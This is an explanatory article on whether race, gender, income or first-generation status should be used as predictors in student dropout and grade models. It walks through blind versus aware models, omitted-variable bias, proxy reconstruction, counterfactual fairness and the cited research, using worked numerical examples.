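# Should Race, Gender, Income or First-Generation Status Be Predictors in Models of Student Outcomes?

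## What it means for a student model to be blind or aware

A student outcome model uses statistics to estimate how likely a student is to drop out, fail a course or graduate. Schools and colleges mostly run such models inside early warning systems, software that scores students by predicted risk so that staff can offer help early. An early example, the "Chicago model", used only attendance, behaviour and course performance from a student's first year of high school, which a human analyst combined. Later systems use machine learning and far more variables. Baker, Esbenshade and colleagues report in *Using Demographic Data as Predictor Variables* that these systems now make predictions about millions of learners.

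The records behind these systems often include a student's race, gender and family income, and whether the student is first-generation (has parents who did not complete college). Educators and researchers disagree about whether a model should receive this information. The law restricts differential treatment by race and gender, and researchers call such characteristics protected attributes. Studies of student data usually treat low income and first-generation status as protected attributes too, though the law often does not. An aware model receives the protected attribute as an input, while a blind model does not.

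### From a student's record to an adviser's call

In *Should College Dropout Prediction Models Include Protected Attributes?*, Yu, Lee and Kizilcec (2021) used the records of 93,457 residential and 24,198 online students at one of the largest public universities in the United States. The records included information such as age, high school grades, test scores, major, course load and first-term marks. They turned each record into 58 features, four of which were protected attributes: gender, first-generation status, membership of an underrepresented minority (anyone neither Asian nor white) and high financial need. Their aware model received all 58 features, and their blind model received only the 54 that were not protected attributes.

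To score Ana, the university first needs a model fitted to the records of earlier students whose outcomes it already knows. Yu and colleagues counted a student as a dropout if the student had not returned a year after first enrolling. They fitted the model to every class except the newest, which entered in fall 2018, and then tested it on that class. In logistic regression, the simpler of their two methods, fitting gives each feature a weight. The weighted features are added up, and a fixed curve converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. Suppose Ana's score is 0.34. Taken at face value, this means that about 34 in every 100 students with records like hers would leave.

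Someone then has to choose a cut-off, the score at which a student gets a flag. Yu and colleagues set theirs so that the share of new students flagged matched the share of earlier students who had dropped out. A college with two advisers might instead flag as many students as they can meet. If the cut-off is 0.30, Ana gets a flag.

*Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes an adviser at a mid-sized public college with a list of forty flagged students, enough for a month of meetings, support plans and referrals to tutoring or financial aid. One is a nineteen-year-old who is managing well but was flagged largely because of her postal code, funding source and first-generation status. An international student who is struggling with coursework in his third language is not on the list, because international students in the historical data mostly finished their studies.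 Both students are composites based on the researchers' earlier fieldwork at an Ontario college and on patterns in its records.

How schools respond to a student's score is the least certain step. From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's education department ran a dropout warning system that used more than 40 features, but the department gave schools no set guidance on how to act on the scores, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025).

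The college also doesn't usually control the whole process. McConvey and colleagues explain that when a college buys a system, the vendor picks the features, defines the outcome and decides what the model should optimise. The college keeps the scores, its own demographic records and the power to move the cut-off. For many institutions, then, a vendor has already chosen between a blind and an aware model. Baker and colleagues report that the risk model in PowerSchool, a widely used school records system, includes demographic predictors, while the rival products BrightBytes and Infinite Campus leave them out.

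### Offering help and rationing places

In an early warning system, students who are flagged are offered help. The same kind of prediction can also be used to ration places. A selective college might admit the applicants with the highest predicted grades, or a department might open an advanced course only to students predicted to pass. In both cases, students who are predicted to do poorly are turned away.

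Including an attribute can help a student in one setting and hurt her in another. Suppose an aware model rates Ana's prospects slightly lower because earlier first-generation students did worse. If the advising office uses the model to decide whom to call, the lower rating moves her up the list. If the admissions office uses it, she may be refused a place. In advising, the more harmful mistake is usually to overlook a struggling student, while in admissions it is to reject an applicant who would have succeeded.

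Sawyer (1985), in *Using Demographic Information in Predicting College Freshman Grades*, a research report for the organisation behind the ACT admissions test, drew a similar line. Sawyer wrote that many people would object to using race or sex as a predictor in highly selective admissions, because candidates compete and some would lose out for their background alone. The problem seemed milder in counselling and course placement. But a single predicted grade can decide both who gets help in a support class and who gets the prize of a seat in an honours section. Even a flag that leads only to help can do harm, as it does to the nineteen-year-old in the Ontario example, who reads it as a judgment that she does not belong.

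### Four jobs for one attribute

A college that knows Ana is a first-generation student can use that fact in four ways, and people who argue about "using demographics" do not always mean the same one.

As a predictor, first-generation status has its own weight in the model and directly affects a student's score. As an input to the cut-off, it changes the score at which a student is flagged but not the score itself, so the college might flag first-generation students at 0.25 and everyone else at 0.30. As a constraint, it is used only while developers fit the model. They might, for example, give more weight to errors about one group until the model makes mistakes equally often for both groups, and the finished formula need not contain the attribute. As an audit label, it doesn't affect predictions, but an analyst uses it to sort the finished predictions by group and compare the mistakes.

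The dispute is about whether to use demographic data as predictors. Baker and colleagues argue against doing so, but they want colleges to keep the data and use it to check whether a model works equally well for each group. A college can therefore use a blind model and still know who its students are. A 2020 review by Paquette and colleagues, which Baker and colleagues cite, found that about half of the educational data mining papers that analysed demographics used them as predictors, and almost as many used them to check models.

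*AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between deliberately omitting an attribute and having data that are missing or off limits. A college that does not have Ana's first-generation status on file can still run a blind model, but it cannot directly check how the model treats students like her, because comparing groups requires group labels.

### Where the two names come from

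Both names come from computer science, and "awareness" changed its meaning on the way into education research. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, proposed that people who are similar for the purposes of a task should get similar treatment. For every two people x and y, their rule reads:

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

M is the decision procedure. It assigns each person a set of probabilities over outcomes, so M(x) might be a 70% chance of a place on a mentoring scheme and a 30% chance of none. The term d(x, y) measures how different x and y are for this task, with 0 meaning no relevant difference. D measures how far apart their sets of probabilities are. With only two outcomes, the simplest version of D is the difference between their chances of a place. So if d(x, y) is 0.1 and x has a 70% chance of a place, y's chance must be between 60% and 80%.

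The awareness in "Fairness Through Awareness" is knowledge of d, the measure of how similar two people are. Dwork and colleagues wanted this measure to be public and open to revision, perhaps by a regulator or a civil rights organisation, and considered obtaining it one of the hardest parts of their scheme. The rule does not require M to receive anyone's race. For example, a lottery that gives every student the same chance satisfies the rule, because D is then zero for every pair of students.

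The measure d may take group membership into account. Dwork and colleagues give the example of admissions offices that add points to the SAT scores of students from disadvantaged groups, which in effect adjusts d. Gajane and Pechenizkiy (2017), in *On Formalizing Fairness in Prediction with Machine Learning*, object that this makes fairness depend entirely on d, because a model can obey the rule and still discriminate if d draws on protected attributes, directly or indirectly.

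Education researchers later used the phrase more simply, to mean explicitly giving protected attributes to a predictive model. This is now the usual sense in writing about student models. Yu and colleagues cite the Dwork paper for the practice, and they label the version of their own model that includes the attributes AWARE.

"Unawareness" has stayed closer to its definition. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, write A for the protected attributes, X for everything else on record and Ŷ for the prediction. A model satisfies fairness through unawareness if the prediction is a function of X alone:

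Ŷ = f(X)

A blind model gives two students with the same X the same prediction, whatever their A. Kusner and colleagues credit this definition with "compelling simplicity" but say its weakness is that X can carry information about A. *Variable Selection in the Context of AI Fairness* (2026) still defines blindness in nearly the same words. *Quantifying fairness and discrimination in predictive models* (2022) has a stricter definition, which requires the cut-off to ignore A as well. A college would not meet it if it scored students without using A but flagged first-generation students at 0.25 and other students at a different cut-off.

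Despite their opposite names, one model can satisfy both ideas, as the student lottery does, because unawareness restricts a model's inputs and Dwork's rule restricts its outputs.

### Counting the mistakes

Arguments about whether blind or aware models are fairer depend on a few measures of error. Suppose a model scores 100 students, and 20 of them later leave.

| | Left | Stayed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
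| Flagged | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 70 | 75 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The base rate, the share of students who left, is 20%. The miss rate is the share of leavers who were not flagged, 5 of 20, or 25%. The false alarm rate is the share of stayers who were flagged, 10 of 80, or 12.5%. The share of flags that were wrong is 10 of 25, or 40%. The last two rates count the same ten students but divide by different totals, so the same model can look accurate to a student who stayed, who had a one-in-eight chance of being flagged, and inaccurate to an adviser, who finds that two in five flagged students stayed.

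Calibration is about whether the scores match the share of students who leave. Suppose the model gives only two scores, 0.60 to the flagged students and 0.07 to the rest. Of the 25 flagged students, 15 left, which is 60%, and about 7% of the other 75 left, so the scores are right overall. Calibration within groups requires the scores to be right for each group separately. If 10 of the flagged students are first-generation and 15 are not, it requires that six of the 10 and nine of the 15 left. If eight and seven had left instead, the table would look the same, but a score of 0.60 would understate the risk for first-generation students and overstate it for the others.

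The technical names for these measures are easy to misread because papers define a "positive" prediction differently. It means dropping out in Yu and colleagues' paper but success in McConvey and colleagues' paper, where a "false positive" is therefore a struggling student whom the system missed.

When two groups have different base rates and prediction is imperfect, no model can make calibration, the false alarm rate, the miss rate and the share of flags that are wrong all equal across the groups. Kleinberg and colleagues proved one version of this result, and Chouldechova proved another.

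### The question in 1985

Colleges could choose between blind and aware models before machine learning came to schools. ACT supplied them with a standard equation that predicted freshman grades without demographic information, and with separate equations for subgroups if they wanted them. Researchers had come to agree that the standard equations tended to predict higher grades than racial and ethnic minorities earned, and lower grades than women and older freshmen earned. Adding the attribute seemed the obvious correction, and Sawyer asked whether a correction based on one class would still help with a later one.

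The study drew on 200 colleges for sex, 256 for race and 216 for age. For each college with enough students in the relevant groups, Sawyer fitted equations to one freshman class of the 1970s and applied them to a class that entered two to four years later. The blind equation used only four ACT subtest scores and four self-reported high school grades. The aware equation added a variable for group membership, which shifted every prediction for that group by a fixed amount. Sawyer combined Black and Chicano students into a single "minority" category because few colleges enrolled enough of either group.

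| Group | Typical error of the blind equation, in grade points | Colleges where adding the attribute made predictions more accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.05 too low | 54% |
| Men | 0.05 too high | 57% |
| Minority students | 0.09 too high | 45% |
| White students | about 0 | 42% |
| Students aged 17 to 19 | 0.06 too high | 60% |
| Students aged 20 and over | 0.20 too low | 69% |

Adding age clearly improved predictions, adding sex improved them a little, and adding race made them worse more often than better. At the typical college, adding race did help, cutting the median overprediction for minority students from 0.09 of a grade point to 0.01. But the largest errors grew. Across colleges, the blind equation's predictions ranged from 0.40 too low to 0.54 too high, while predictions that included race ranged from 0.59 too low to 0.66 too high.

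Sawyer traced much of this to changes in colleges' average grades between the two classes, which mattered more than the gap between groups. If minority students' grades rose over those years, a correction that lowered their predicted grades moved the predictions further from the grades they actually earned. Small groups added noise, since a weight estimated from a few dozen students is imprecise. Fully separate equations, which need many more weights, improved accuracy for minority students at only 28% of colleges.

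The colleges volunteered and the data are about fifty years old, so the percentages are a poor guide to a present-day system. The method is still useful, because a weight that fits last year's students can be wrong for next year's, and the error can be found only by testing on a later class. Yu and colleagues held back their newest class for testing for the same reason.

### What each side holds

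The case for awareness starts with students who have similar records but different chances of leaving. If one student is more likely to leave because of discrimination or hardship that no other feature captures, a blind model still gives both the same score. It also leaves staff with only grades, absences and behaviour to explain who is at risk, which implies that the cause lies entirely with the student. Yu and colleagues add that deliberately leaving the attributes out can amount to a "colorblind" ideology that keeps existing inequalities in place, and they favour including them even where few predictions change. Much of this case depends on how much hardship the other features already capture.

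Baker and colleagues argue that an adviser can act on absences or late assignments but not on race. If a model uses race as a predictor, it can keep counting against a student however much her attendance improves, which they call a form of "demographic destiny". Refitting the model on newer classes would shrink the weight on race if the gap between groups had closed, so the objection is strongest for models that a college fits once and never refits. They also describe a wealthy white student who is failing classes and often absent. A model that relies heavily on demographics may still rate him low-risk, so he may never appear on an adviser's list.

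## What deleting the attribute does to the model

When a college deletes first-generation status from a model, the higher dropout rate of first-generation students stays in the data. The model is still fitted to past outcomes, so part of that difference shifts onto other inputs that are more common among first-generation students. Statisticians call this distortion omitted-variable bias.

### How the weight moves

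Suppose a college records two yes-or-no facts about each student. G is 1 for first-generation students and 0 for everyone else. P is 1 for students from a certain set of postcodes, where many first-generation students live, so P is a proxy for G. Suppose also that the actual risk of dropping out is:

risk = 0.10 + 0.10·G + 0.10·P

With enough data, an aware regression recovers these weights, b(G) = 0.10 and b(P) = 0.10. A blind regression receives only P, so it must give one prediction to everyone with P = 1 and another to everyone with P = 0. Linear regression minimises squared error, and the single number with the smallest squared error for a set of students is their average. The two predictions are therefore:

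- for P = 1: 0.10 + b(P) + b(G) × (share of G among P = 1)
- for P = 0: 0.10 + b(G) × (share of G among P = 0)

The weight on P in the blind model is the difference between them:

b(P) + b(G) × [share of G among P = 1 minus share of G among P = 0]

If first-generation students make up 70% of those with P = 1 and 20% of those with P = 0, the weight on P rises from 0.10 to 0.10 + 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.15. The blind model predicts 0.27 for P = 1 and 0.12 for P = 0. With 100 students of each kind, the results look like this:

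| Student | Number | Actual risk | Blind prediction | Error in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-generation, P = 1 | 70 | 30% | 27% | 3 too low |
| Not first-generation, P = 1 | 30 | 20% | 27% | 7 too high |
| First-generation, P = 0 | 20 | 20% | 12% | 8 too low |
| Not first-generation, P = 0 | 80 | 10% | 12% | 2 too high |

The students in the two middle rows have the same actual risk, but their predictions are 15 points apart. With a cut-off of 15%, the college would flag the students in one row and miss those in the other. An analyst who checked the scores without group labels would find nothing wrong, because the errors cancel out among students with the same postcode value.

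With many inputs, the missing effect spreads across all of them, according to how much each one helps to predict G. The formula is exact only for linear regression, but more flexible methods face the same problem because they also estimate an average outcome for students whose records look alike. *Fairness-aware machine learning* (Žliobaitė, 2017) lists incomplete inputs as one way a model can discriminate even if its training data contain no unfair decisions.

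### Recovering the attribute from other inputs

Critics of blind models often merge the claim that proxies let a model reconstruct the deleted attribute with the claim that this reconstruction causes harm, but either can be true without the other.

Researchers test for reconstruction by training a second model to predict the attribute from the blind model's inputs, then checking it on held-back records. They often score it by AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen member of the group above a randomly chosen non-member, which is 50% for random guessing.

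A model can recover a deleted attribute almost completely from rich text. In *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) studied 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy. They left out the gender field and used a language model to convert each applicant's CV, essays, transcripts and reference letters into about 1,000 numbers. A simple regression on those numbers predicted gender with an AUC of 99.6%. This is unsurprising because the documents contained names and pronouns, but Isley and colleagues warn that signals of gender often remain even after such markers are removed.

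Ordinary student records reveal less. In *The Promise and Peril for Universities Using Correlates of Race in Admissions*, Long (2015) tested how well a university could identify Black, Hispanic and Native American applicants from everything else it might know about them. Long used a regression to estimate each student's probability of belonging to one of these groups. In a dataset with N minority students, Long tagged the N students with the highest probabilities and counted how many tags were correct.

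| Records | Inputs | Correct by chance | Correct with all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,705 applicants to the University of Texas at Austin, 1998–2000 | 33 | 19.0% | 53.9% |
| 119,879 people aged 15 to 17 in a 2011 census survey | 35 | 34.7% | 64.1% |
| 15,240 tenth graders in a detailed 2002 education survey | 195 | 28.6% | 82.3% |

The Texas records are the closest to what a college has on file. Even with test scores, class rank, parents' education, father's income and details of the high school, nearly half of the applicants the method tagged as minority were not. Because it tagged as many applicants as there were minority applicants, it also missed nearly half of the minority applicants.

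The education survey gave much better results, mainly because it included questions about friends. Knowing whether a student's best friend belonged to a minority group raised the share of correct tags from 28.6% to 74.5% by itself. Long then removed 24 inputs that a college would struggle to collect or defend, including the race of friends and attendance at religious services with parents. The remaining 171 inputs still gave 75.7%, so enough weak inputs together can replace a strong one.

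Long also examined what happens when a university that wants to admit more minority students replaces race with the predicted probability. Because the proxies are imperfect, some of the advantage goes to applicants who are not minorities. To admit as many minority students as before, the university must give the probability more weight than it gave race, so everything else it values in an applicant counts for less. Long did not recommend the method. Texas universities had tried something milder after a 1996 court ruling stopped them from considering race. According to earlier work that Long cites, the University of Texas at Austin changed the weights on other characteristics and reversed about a third of the drop in the minority share of admitted students.

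A high score on a reconstruction test shows only that the information is available, not that the outcome model uses it. In the postcode example, if b(G) were zero, P would predict G just as well, but deleting G would change nothing. A popular kind of evidence for reconstruction comes from comparing models with and without the attribute. *A survey of bias in Machine Learning* (2020) did this for gender on the Adult dataset, a standard set of US census records used to predict who has a high income. Removing gender barely changed accuracy or the ratio between the groups' rates of favourable predictions. The survey concludes that the algorithms very likely rebuilt gender from correlated variables. They may have, but the result would look the same if gender had added little to the other inputs. Training a second model to predict gender would help to tell these explanations apart. A later section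 describes a test of this kind that Yu and colleagues ran on their student records.

### When reconstruction does harm

Whether a proxy does harm depends on why the group's recorded outcomes are worse. Suppose first that the extra 10 points for first-generation students in the example are real, perhaps because they have less money to fall back on. The blind model then understates their risk by 4.1 points on average. It would understate their risk by 5.5 points if they were spread evenly across the postcodes, because P would then carry no information about G. Partly reconstructing G from P therefore helps first-generation students as a group, if the college uses the scores to offer support. It harms those whose postcode is more typical of the other group, such as the 20 first-generation students with P = 0.

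Now suppose that the model predicts course failure, and that the 10 points exist only because instructors mark first-generation students more harshly. The numbers are the same, but failing grades are now a biased outcome measure because they overstate how many first-generation students have not learned the material. An aware model reproduces the bias in full and overstates every first-generation student's risk by 10 points. The blind model overstates risk by an average of 5.9 points for first-generation students and 3.4 points for others, so it cuts the unfair gap between them from 10 points to 2.5. The blind model still does some harm because it partly reconstructs the attribute, but it does less than the aware model, which uses the attribute directly.

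Isley and colleagues proved a general version of this result. To measure a model's bias, they prepare a male-presenting and a female-presenting version of each application and take the average difference in predicted score. If the bias in the recorded outcomes depends only on gender, then:

bias of the model = baseline bias + (men's advantage in the recorded outcomes) × (how strongly the inputs encode gender)

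The baseline is the bias the model would have if the outcomes were recorded fairly. The last term is the change in the estimated probability that an applicant is male when the application switches from female-presenting to male-presenting. If the inputs contain no trace of gender, this term is zero and the model inherits no bias from the recorded outcomes.

To test the formula, they treated the admissions officers' real scores, on a scale from 4 to 20, as the truth and added an artificial advantage for men. The formula's last term was 0.91 in their data, so a two-point advantage for men in the recorded scores would add about 1.8 points to the model's bias, even though the model never received the gender field. As they increased the advantage, the measured bias broadly followed the prediction.

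Even with no artificial advantage, the model favoured female-presenting applications by 0.64 points, though the margin of error was almost as large (0.56). Isley and colleagues suggest that the text embeddings missed some things that mattered to the admissions officers and were more common among women, so the model used signs of gender as a proxy for them. This is omitted-variable bias again, but here the missing variable is a qualification. They offer the same explanation for Amazon's well-known hiring algorithm, which penalised CVs containing the word "women's". A model that lacked some job-relevant information could have learned that penalty from fair decisions, although most commentators blamed prejudice in past hiring.

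*Algorithmic Fairness in Business Analytics* (2022) concludes that omitting sensitive attributes is neither necessary nor sufficient to prevent unequal outcomes. Its example is also from Amazon, which said it had used no data on race to decide where to offer free same-day delivery. The postcode example supports this conclusion, but omission can still have an effect. In the harsh-marking case, it removed three-quarters of the inherited gap.

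### Deleting the proxies too

If the model can still infer the attribute from proxies, a college could delete those too. In the postcode example, this leaves no inputs, so the model predicts the overall average risk of 19.5% for every student. The typical error (the square root of the average squared error) doubles from 4.3 points to 8.6. The model no longer uses postcode as a proxy for group, but it also loses the 10 points of risk that postcode predicted for everyone.

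Real proxies for race are harder to give up. In Long's Texas data, the three best predictors of minority status were the high school's average test score, the student's own test score and whether the father earned at least $80,000. The two test scores are academic measures that a model of student outcomes would normally include. A college that deleted every input correlated with race would have little left to predict with.

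A less drastic method, orthogonalisation, keeps each input but removes its correlation with the attribute. In the example, 78% of first-generation students and 27% of other students have P = 1. The college subtracts each group's average P from its members' values, so a first-generation student with P = 1 now has 0.22 and another student with P = 1 has 0.73. It then fits the model to these adjusted values.

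| Student | Actual risk | Prediction with P deleted | Prediction with P adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-generation, P = 1 | 30% | 19.5% | 21.7% |
| Not first-generation, P = 1 | 20% | 19.5% | 26.8% |
| First-generation, P = 0 | 20% | 19.5% | 11.7% |
| Not first-generation, P = 0 | 10% | 19.5% | 16.8% |

Both groups now have an average prediction of 19.5%. But the students most likely to leave, first-generation students with P = 1, get a lower score than other students from the same postcodes. An advising office would call the wrong people first. Isley and colleagues make a similar objection about admissions, where forcing groups to have equal averages can penalise qualified applicants. The adjustment makes sense if a college believes the whole difference between the groups is an error in the records, including the part explained by postcode. It also requires the college to know each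 student's first-generation status, even though the final regression doesn't use it.

Isley and colleagues prefer to choose inputs for their relevance. They replaced the general text embeddings with hundreds of expert-written criteria covering coursework, grades, work experience and the content of reference letters, and had language models score each application against them. Models trained on these scores reduced the disparities between men and women and selected better applicants, as judged by the officers' original scores. Discarding information improved the selection because that information carried much of the artificial bias. The advantage should shrink where the recorded outcomes are accurate.

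### Asking what would have happened to the same student

The examples so far compare groups. Counterfactual fairness, which Kusner and colleagues proposed, is a test for one student at a time: would the prediction be the same if she had belonged to a different group? In symbols, for a student with attribute a and other characteristics x, and for every possible prediction y and alternative attribute a′:

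P(Ŷ with A set to a equals y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ with A set to a′ equals y | X = x, A = a)

The attribute may have influenced other fields in the student's record, so changing it alone is not enough. The calculation needs a causal model, a set of equations describing how each characteristic depends on others and on background factors U that the attribute does not affect. An analyst first infers the student's U from her record, then changes the attribute, recomputes everything that depends on it, and runs the prediction model on the altered record.

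Kusner and colleagues use car insurance to show how a blind model can fail this test. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and also prefer red cars. Members of one racial group prefer red cars too, but they are no more aggressive than anyone else and have no more accidents. An insurer that uses car colour and ignores race will overcharge members of that group.

Suppose that a driver's liking for red equals their aggressiveness, plus 1 if they belong to a particular racial group. If a member and a non-member both have an aggressiveness of 2, the member scores 3 for liking red and the non-member scores 2. A model that omits race predicts more accidents for the member. A regression that includes race gives it a weight that exactly cancels the extra point, so both drivers get the same prediction. Omitting race therefore makes the model unfair in this example.

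Student data could contain similar cases. Suppose that struggling students often log in to the course website after midnight, and so do low-income students who work evening shifts and are doing fine. A blind model would predict higher risk for both because of their late logins, while an aware model could correct for this among low-income students. Here b(G) is negative, so deleting the attribute overstates the group's risk, whereas in the postcode example b(G) was positive and deleting the attribute understated the risk.

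The surest way to pass the counterfactual test is to use only inputs that the attribute does not affect, but Kusner and colleagues concede that there may be few or none. They used a survey of 21,790 students at 163 US law schools to predict first-year grades from college grades and admission test scores. Neither input qualified, because they believed that race and sex had affected all three measures. One solution was to predict college grades and test scores from race and sex and keep only the part that these did not explain, much as in the postcode adjustment. The other was to estimate a hidden "knowledge" variable that affects all the grades and test scores.

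| Model | Typical prediction error |
|---|---|
| All inputs, including race and sex | 0.873 |
| Blind | 0.894 |
| Unexplained part of grades and test scores | 0.918 |
| Hidden knowledge variable | 0.929 |

Deleting race and sex raised the error by about 2% compared with the model that used all the inputs, and the two counterfactually fair models raised it by 5% and 6%. The model without race and sex still failed the counterfactual fairness test for race, though by less than the full model. Both nearly passed for sex, which had little effect on grades or test scores. These results depend on a causal diagram that Kusner and colleagues drew, assumed was true, and used to generate the counterfactual students.

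This dependence leads to the main objection. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) points out that someone must choose which alternative world to consider and justify treating it as close to the real one. If Ana's parents had finished college, the family might live at a different address, and she might have gone to a different high school or chosen a different major. Each set of assumptions gives a different counterfactual Ana and possibly a different verdict on the model. Race is even harder to handle this way, because it is tied to a person's ancestry and neighbourhood and to how other people have treated them since birth.

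Kusner and colleagues reply that "changing race" is shorthand for many more specific changes, some of which are possible. Experimenters who swap the names on job applications, for example, change how employers perceive an applicant's race. This answers the objection that the idea is meaningless, but a college still has to decide which causal diagram to use. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that data cannot in general settle that choice, since infinitely many sets of equations fit the same observations.

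Researchers also dispute whether counterfactual fairness adds anything to demographic parity, a simpler test that requires predictions to follow the same distribution in every group. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (Rosenblatt, 2022) argues that any counterfactually fair algorithm satisfies demographic parity, and that a trivial change makes any algorithm with demographic parity counterfactually fair. A reply, *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024), rejects the equivalence. If Rosenblatt is right, a counterfactually fair warning system with a single cut-off would flag the same share of first-generation students as of others, even if a far larger share of them were about to leave. That might suit a college rationing places, but it would be a poor way to decide which students to help.

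### When to withhold the attribute

*Variable Selection in the Context of AI Fairness* makes the broadest case against deleting any variable. It recommends training on every potentially relevant variable and then assessing fairness. The paper presents its argument as general and uses no real dataset, so the argument does not depend on a favourable choice of data.

The argument for keeping the sensitive variables is that a model trained on all the variables has the smallest error, so removing the sensitive ones increases the error and can introduce more bias. The smaller model may then be less fair than the full one, equally fair or fairer. The conclusion is that the full model is "usually preferable", since it is at least as fair in two of these three cases.

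The last step fails because counting cases does not show how often each one occurs. The earlier steps also have problems. In the harsh-marking example, the aware model matches the recorded grades better but is less fair, so smaller error does not always mean less bias. An extra variable can also increase the error on new students, as race often did in Sawyer's study. The paper offers a useful check, which is to copy one person's record many times, vary only the sensitive attribute, and see whether the predictions change. If they hardly change, deleting the attribute will make little difference.

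Liang, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithm Design*, give more precise conditions. In their model, a designer wants low error rates for two groups and a small gap between them. A designer who also controls the algorithm has no reason to withhold an input, because they can set the algorithm to ignore it. But often someone else sets the algorithm and cares only about overall accuracy. The designer can then influence the result only by banning inputs, blurring them or adding noise. A college that buys a warning system from a vendor may be in this position.

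Withholding information can then be the best choice. Suppose a placement test is always right about one group and right 60% of the time about the other, and without it every decision is a coin toss. With the test, a vendor who cares only about accuracy makes no errors for the first group and 40% errors for the second. A designer who cares most about the gap in error rates would rather ban the test and accept 50% errors for both. If the designer can also use group identity, it is better to add noise to the first group's results until both groups have 40% errors.

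The effect of deleting group identity itself depends on whether the other inputs have a property that Liang and colleagues call group balance. Inputs are balanced if the algorithm that works best for each group makes fewer errors about that group than about the other. They are skewed if the algorithm that works best for one group still makes more errors about that group than about the other, as can happen when the records describe that group less accurately. Under a mild assumption about the vendor's incentives, excluding group identity makes every designer worse off if and only if the other inputs are strictly balanced.

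So a designer has grounds to withhold group identity when someone with different aims sets the algorithm and the remaining inputs are not strictly balanced. Liang and colleagues show that with suitably balanced inputs, the designer can gain by releasing some information about identity, even to a vendor who is hostile to one group. Their result assumes that the designer can release that information selectively, for instance by adding noise for one group only. Many colleges can only share the whole field or withhold it, and the theorem does not show that sharing it in full is better than withholding it.

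A college that keeps group labels can check whether its inputs are balanced between groups by training a separate model on each group and testing both models on everyone. Liang and colleagues did this with two sets of hospital records. In the first, the model trained on Black patients misclassified 4.2% of Black patients and 1.9% of white patients, and the model trained on white patients misclassified 4.9% and 1.8%. Both models made more errors on Black patients, so the inputs were skewed against them. In the second, both models misclassified about 39% of women and about 39% of men.

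## What adding the attribute lets the model learn

A model that is given a student's group can fit two patterns that a model without it can only approximate from variables correlated with group. One is a difference in level, where the model raises or lowers every prediction for a group by a fixed amount. The other is a difference in slope, where an extra test point, for example, raises the prediction more for one group than for another.

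### A different level for each group

Suppose a student's college grade average (on the US scale, where 4.0 is the top) equals her preparation divided by 400. Her admissions test score equals her preparation, plus 50 points if she is in group A, because only students in that group get coaching. A student in group A who scores 1200 has a preparation of 1150 and will average 2.875. A student in group B with the same score will average 3.00.

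An aware regression subtracts 0.125 from the prediction for every student in group A and predicts correctly for both groups. A blind regression has to give everyone who scores 1200 the same prediction, which is about 2.94 if every score has equal numbers of students from the two groups.

Suppose a college wants to admit everyone who will average at least 3.00. With the aware model, students in group A need a score of 1250 and students in group B need 1200, while the blind model sets the cutoff at 1225 for everyone. A college using the blind model would admit a group A student with 1225, who will average 2.94, and reject a group B student with 1220, who would have averaged 3.05.

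An essay in Inside Higher Ed argues for race-aware admissions with a similar pair of students. Both score 1400 on the SAT, one on the first attempt with no preparation and the other on the third attempt with weekly tutoring. But the regression is fitted only to grades. If students in group B with a 1200 had earned lower grades than students in group A with a 1200, perhaps because more of them had jobs during term, the regression would have subtracted points from group B.

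### A different slope

Suppose next that a college predicts grades from a test and from school grades, both converted to a four-point scale. For group A, the two are equally informative:

college grades = 0.5 × test + 0.5 × school grades

Many students in group B can afford to sit the test only once, so their scores depend more on luck:

college grades = 0.2 × test + 0.8 × school grades

If 80% of students belong to group A and the two groups have similar records, a blind regression settles on weights of 0.44 for the test and 0.56 for school grades. These weights are close to right for group A. Here is what they do to two students in group B:

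| B student | Test | School grades | Actual college grades | Blind prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | 3.6 | 2.8 | 2.96 | 3.15 |
| Bea | 2.6 | 3.4 | 3.24 | 3.05 |

The blind model ranks Ben above Bea, although Bea will do better. Raising or lowering the predictions for all B students by the same amount would not change their order. A college can correct an error in level afterwards by moving a group's cut-off, but not an error in slope, because a cut-off only determines how far down the group's list the college goes.

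A plain regression with group membership as one more input can fit a difference in level between groups, but not different slopes. To fit different slopes, developers have to multiply group membership by the other inputs, fit a separate equation for each group, or use a flexible method such as decision trees. All of these need plenty of data on the smaller group, which is why Sawyer's separate equations rarely improved predictions for minority students.

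### Why a preference for fairness need not change the ranking

*Algorithmic Fairness* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2018) makes the best-known argument for awareness, which is that wanting a fairer result is no reason to change how a model makes its predictions.

One theorem concerns two planners who have the same number of places to fill. The efficient planner cares only about how well the admitted students will do, while the equitable planner also cares about how many places go to a disadvantaged group. According to the theorem, both should rank applicants with the best available predictor, which includes race if race improves it. They differ only in the cut-off they set for each group.

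The proof is short. Let f(x, g) be the expected college grades of an applicant with record x from group g, and let K be the number of places. The efficient planner chooses the K applicants with the largest total f. The equitable planner maximises

total f + v(n)

where n is the number of disadvantaged applicants admitted and v increases with n. Fix n at 20. The value v(20) is the same whichever 20 people they are, so the planner does best by taking the 20 disadvantaged applicants with the highest f, and the K − 20 others with the highest f. This reasoning works for every n, including the one the planner likes best. The planner's preference for equity therefore determines n, and n determines the two cut-offs, but f stays the same.

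Suppose there are four places. The disadvantaged applicants have expected grades of 3.4, 3.1 and 2.9, and the others have 3.6, 3.5, 3.3 and 3.2. The efficient planner admits the top four, only one of whom is disadvantaged. An equitable planner who would give up as much as 0.3 grade points for each additional disadvantaged student replaces the 3.3 applicant with the 3.1 applicant, but stops there because the next swap would lose 0.6. If a poor model had reversed the predictions for the 3.1 and 2.9 applicants, the planner would have admitted the weaker one, losing another 0.2 grade points without making the class any more diverse.

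The case for including race follows from this, since a planner who controls the model can always ignore an input, as Liang and colleagues also noted. But the case depends on the model estimating f well, which it may not do for small groups.

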